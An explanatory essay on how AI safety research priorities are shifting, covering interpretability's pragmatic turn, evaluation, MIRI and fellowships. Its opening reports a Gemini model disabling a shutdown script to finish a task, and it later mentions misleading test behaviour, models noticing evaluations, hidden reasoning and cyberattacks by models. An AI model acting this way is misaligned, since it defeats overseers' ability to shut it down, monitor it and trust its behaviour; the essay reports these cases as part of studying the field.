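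Some of the team's new work doesn't involve looking inside models. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that the model seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied.

Nanda and colleagues say this broader approach isn't really mechanistic interpretability, the usual name for research that reverse-engineers models, and that they don't much care what their team is called. The team has changed its work but kept its name, which is the opposite of relabelling. This could even raise a count of interpretability papers, because the team used to concentrate on work that both used a model's internals and aimed to understand the model, and now either is enough.

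### Defenders of the ambitious goal

One commenter on the announcement objected that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted what Newton's or Darwin's work would lead to. On this view, researchers who consider only projects likely to bring benefits within ten years will miss the most valuable ones. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller improvements.

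*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 reply, instead objects that the pragmatic approach compares interpretability with methods that use only a model's outputs and take less effort. The research that wins this comparison survives, but it may not be the research that produces the most understanding.

That is a serious problem when an easier method works today but may fail on later models. It is less serious when the easier method has already failed, as with Sonnet 4.5, whose behaviour in tests was misleading. Nanda and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They disagree among themselves about how much basic science to do, but they want some of the field to keep doing it.

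Braun argues that jobs and funding discourage ambitious research, and that funders find ambitious proposals hard to judge because they often lack short-term milestones. He counts some mechanistic interpretability as ambitious, but not work that applies sparse autoencoders to a new problem or improves them slightly. By that standard, some of the research the pragmatists turned away from was never very ambitious.

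Some researchers in the field also still support the goal. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in a blog post that neural networks may be easier to understand than people thought. Other researchers responded with praise and scepticism.

### How far the turn has spread

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has moved from trying to understand models fully to research that could help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months, though it still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

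Unlike Google DeepMind, Lindsey mainly cites safety work's more urgent need for interpretability, rather than disappointing methods. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less by reading what it writes. Anthropic also needs to explain real incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on real systems.

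The two announcements are not independent evidence, since Lindsey commented on a draft of Google DeepMind's. But the shift extends beyond the two companies. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) announced a similar move a year before Google DeepMind did. Tan wanted to understand a model's goals and beliefs, and cared about small mechanisms, such as how a model does arithmetic, only if they helped with that.

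Many people who change their minds probably never make such statements. One commenter thanked Nanda for writing openly about the change because "most people pivot quietly". Statements can also exaggerate a change. Nanda and colleagues admit that they often discussed complete reverse-engineering, but that it is harder to say how much of it researchers did in practice. They consider sparse autoencoders too inaccurate to count as reverse-engineering.

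The clearest change was in the standard for success. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders reproduced a model's activations using only a few latents. The team now asks whether a method helps with a task and whether something simpler would work as well.

Headcounts would have shown growth instead. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists ten interpretability organisations, and the six founded in 2024 account for 57 of the 122 full-time equivalents (FTEs). Interpretability was therefore adding organisations quickly just before one of its leading teams lost confidence in the field's most popular method. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, likewise says that the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, but that its most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

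### Evaluation outside the conferences

Evaluation has grown mainly through new institutions. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Britain's AISI has 50 technical FTEs, METR has 31 and Apollo Research has 19. All three date from 2023, and together they account for about 17% of total technical FTEs. But dangerous-capability evaluations make up only 2.4% of the safety papers at the conferences.

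Part of this gap comes from definitions, since evaluation also covers red-teaming. Adding the 286 red-teaming papers brings the total to 341, or 15% of the safety papers, which is close to the 17% for staff. The similarity is partly a coincidence, since most of the papers come from outside the listed organisations, but it suggests that evaluation is more common at conferences than the smaller figure implies.

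Evaluators also publish much of their work in reports, which the conference count leaves out. A company deciding whether to release a model needs results within weeks and has little reason to wait for a conference.

Founding dates can make a subject look newer than it is. METR, for example, began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, which appears in the list as a theoretical organisation. Some evaluation topics are also old concerns that researchers have only recently been able to test. Nanda and colleagues note that researchers had discussed for years whether models could recognise when they were being tested, but saw very little of this before 2025.

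Even so, evaluation's rise appears to be more than general growth. The three organisations account for about a third of the roughly 300 technical FTEs that the field added between 2022 and 2025. Evaluation also received most of the money in Open Philanthropy's listed technical grants for 2024.

That spending alone could have reflected one funder's temporary preference. AISI makes the shift more likely to last because it has a government budget planned until 2030. The work also has a different purpose, since evaluators try to find out whether a model is dangerous, while alignment researchers try to make it less dangerous. But there is little evidence that researchers gave up alignment for evaluation, because alignment training is still the second-largest topic at the conferences.

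### MIRI's move to advocacy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was the best-known centre for agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoning agent should behave. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists MIRI's technical research as having 10 FTEs and closing in 2024. It also lists MIRI as an advocacy organisation from 2024, with 5 FTEs.

This is a clear change of direction for MIRI but a tiny change in the field's totals. MIRI's 10 FTEs are only 1.6% of the 629 on the technical list, which includes organisations that have closed. The loss is much larger for agent foundations, where MIRI accounted for 10 of the 18 FTEs and three other organisations account for the rest.

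The list's dates can't show a gradual handover from researchers to campaigners, so the move may have been less abrupt than it looks. They also don't show why MIRI made it. One commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement wrote that MIRI and a few others had hoped for a fundamental understanding of intelligence, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, no longer thinks this is plausible. If so, MIRI changed its work because it lost hope in its old research, not just because advocacy had become easier to fund.

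Others in the field have made choices somewhat similar to MIRI's. Technical work fell from about 75% of the field's FTEs in 2022 to 55% in 2025, and leaders at the 2026 summit preferred to put extra resources into advocacy and policy. But the number of technical FTEs doubled over the same period, so the fall in share doesn't mean many technical researchers followed MIRI.

### What new researchers are learning

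A change of direction can appear in training programmes before it appears at conferences. A project that a mentor offers this winter may lead to a conference paper a year later, and the trainee may keep working on the subject for much longer.

*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, published by Garg on 2 December 2026, uses this idea. Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled each with its research themes. He treats each project as a bet by experienced researchers on what the next generation should learn.

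The main difficulty is deciding what counts as one bet. A mentor stream at MATS can take several fellows, while a project elsewhere may take one or two. Counting each stream or project as one bet would give too much weight to programmes that list many small projects. SPAR (2026) listed 137 projects for the spring, and MATS had room for about 100 mentors that summer.

A project can also have more than one theme label. One SPAR project, on detecting signs of deception and power-seeking inside a model, has the labels "Alignment", "AI control" and "Mechanistic interpretability". Suppose 100 projects have 200 labels between them, and 40 projects have the interpretability label. Interpretability then accounts for 40% of projects but 20% of labels. Comparing one year's share of projects with another year's share of labels would show a change even if nothing had changed.

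Fellowships are worth watching because they can show a new direction before conference papers do. At SPAR, control is already a standard label, although it hardly appears at the conferences. If fellows continue this work, more papers should follow.

A list of projects reflects what mentors offer, which may differ from what applicants want or what the field needs. Mentors tend to offer the work they already do, so a programme may be slow to pick up new ideas from elsewhere. Garg describes the programmes at one point in time, and repeating the exercise next year with the same labels would be a much better test of whether trainees are changing direction.

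### Reviews of research agendas

*Understanding AI Alignment Research* (2022) sorted alignment research into clusters of similar documents. This method can reveal topics that a fixed list leaves out, including new ones that nobody has named yet. But the clusters may also change if researchers start using different words for the same work.

The yearly *Shallow Review* of technical safety lists active research agendas. Comparing its editions is a good way to see which agendas are new and which have disappeared. It is less suitable for measuring each agenda's share of the field, because an agenda gets an entry whether it has one researcher or fifty.

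*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists three active organisations each for agent foundations and evaluation, but agent foundations has 8 FTEs and evaluation has 100. Counting only organisations would make the two subjects look the same size. A cluster analysis of forum posts could mislead in the other direction, since a few prolific writers can look like a large school of thought.

### Is this a paradigm shift?

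People sometimes call a large change in a field a paradigm shift, a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists in a mature field share a paradigm, which includes examples of successful work that show them which problems to solve and what a good answer looks like. They work within it until too many results fail to fit. A revolution happens when most scientists in the field adopt a rival paradigm. Before a field has its first paradigm, competing schools argue about its foundations.

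AI safety as a whole is closer to that early stage. Researchers disagree about which harms belong to the field, and even the largest conference topic has little more than a quarter of the papers. Someone who red-teams chatbots and someone who proves theorems about ideal agents may share a worry, but they use different methods and would have different standards for a good result. MIRI's departure from technical research therefore didn't overturn a paradigm the whole field shared.

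Research on sparse autoencoders fits Kuhn's account better. Many researchers used the same tool, worked on its known flaws and judged improvements by similar measures. Then disappointing results accumulated. But Nanda and colleagues recommend using whatever method succeeds at the task, including sparse autoencoders, and don't offer another theory of how models work to replace the old one.

One commenter on their announcement was more hopeful. The commenter quoted Kuhn's remark that paradigms succeed by solving a few problems that practitioners consider acute, and argued that solving proxy tasks is a sign that a field has become paradigmatic. That could happen if many teams adopted the same tasks and agreed on why certain methods worked. Under the pragmatic approach, each team is currently encouraged to choose tasks that suit its own skills, which makes such agreement less likely.

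Kuhn also focuses mostly on problems that arise within a science, whereas many changes in AI safety begin with changes in AI. Lindsey's reasons for changing priorities, for example, include models that reveal less of their reasoning. Medical research may be a closer comparison. When a new virus appears, many researchers change what they study, often without changing their basic theory of disease.
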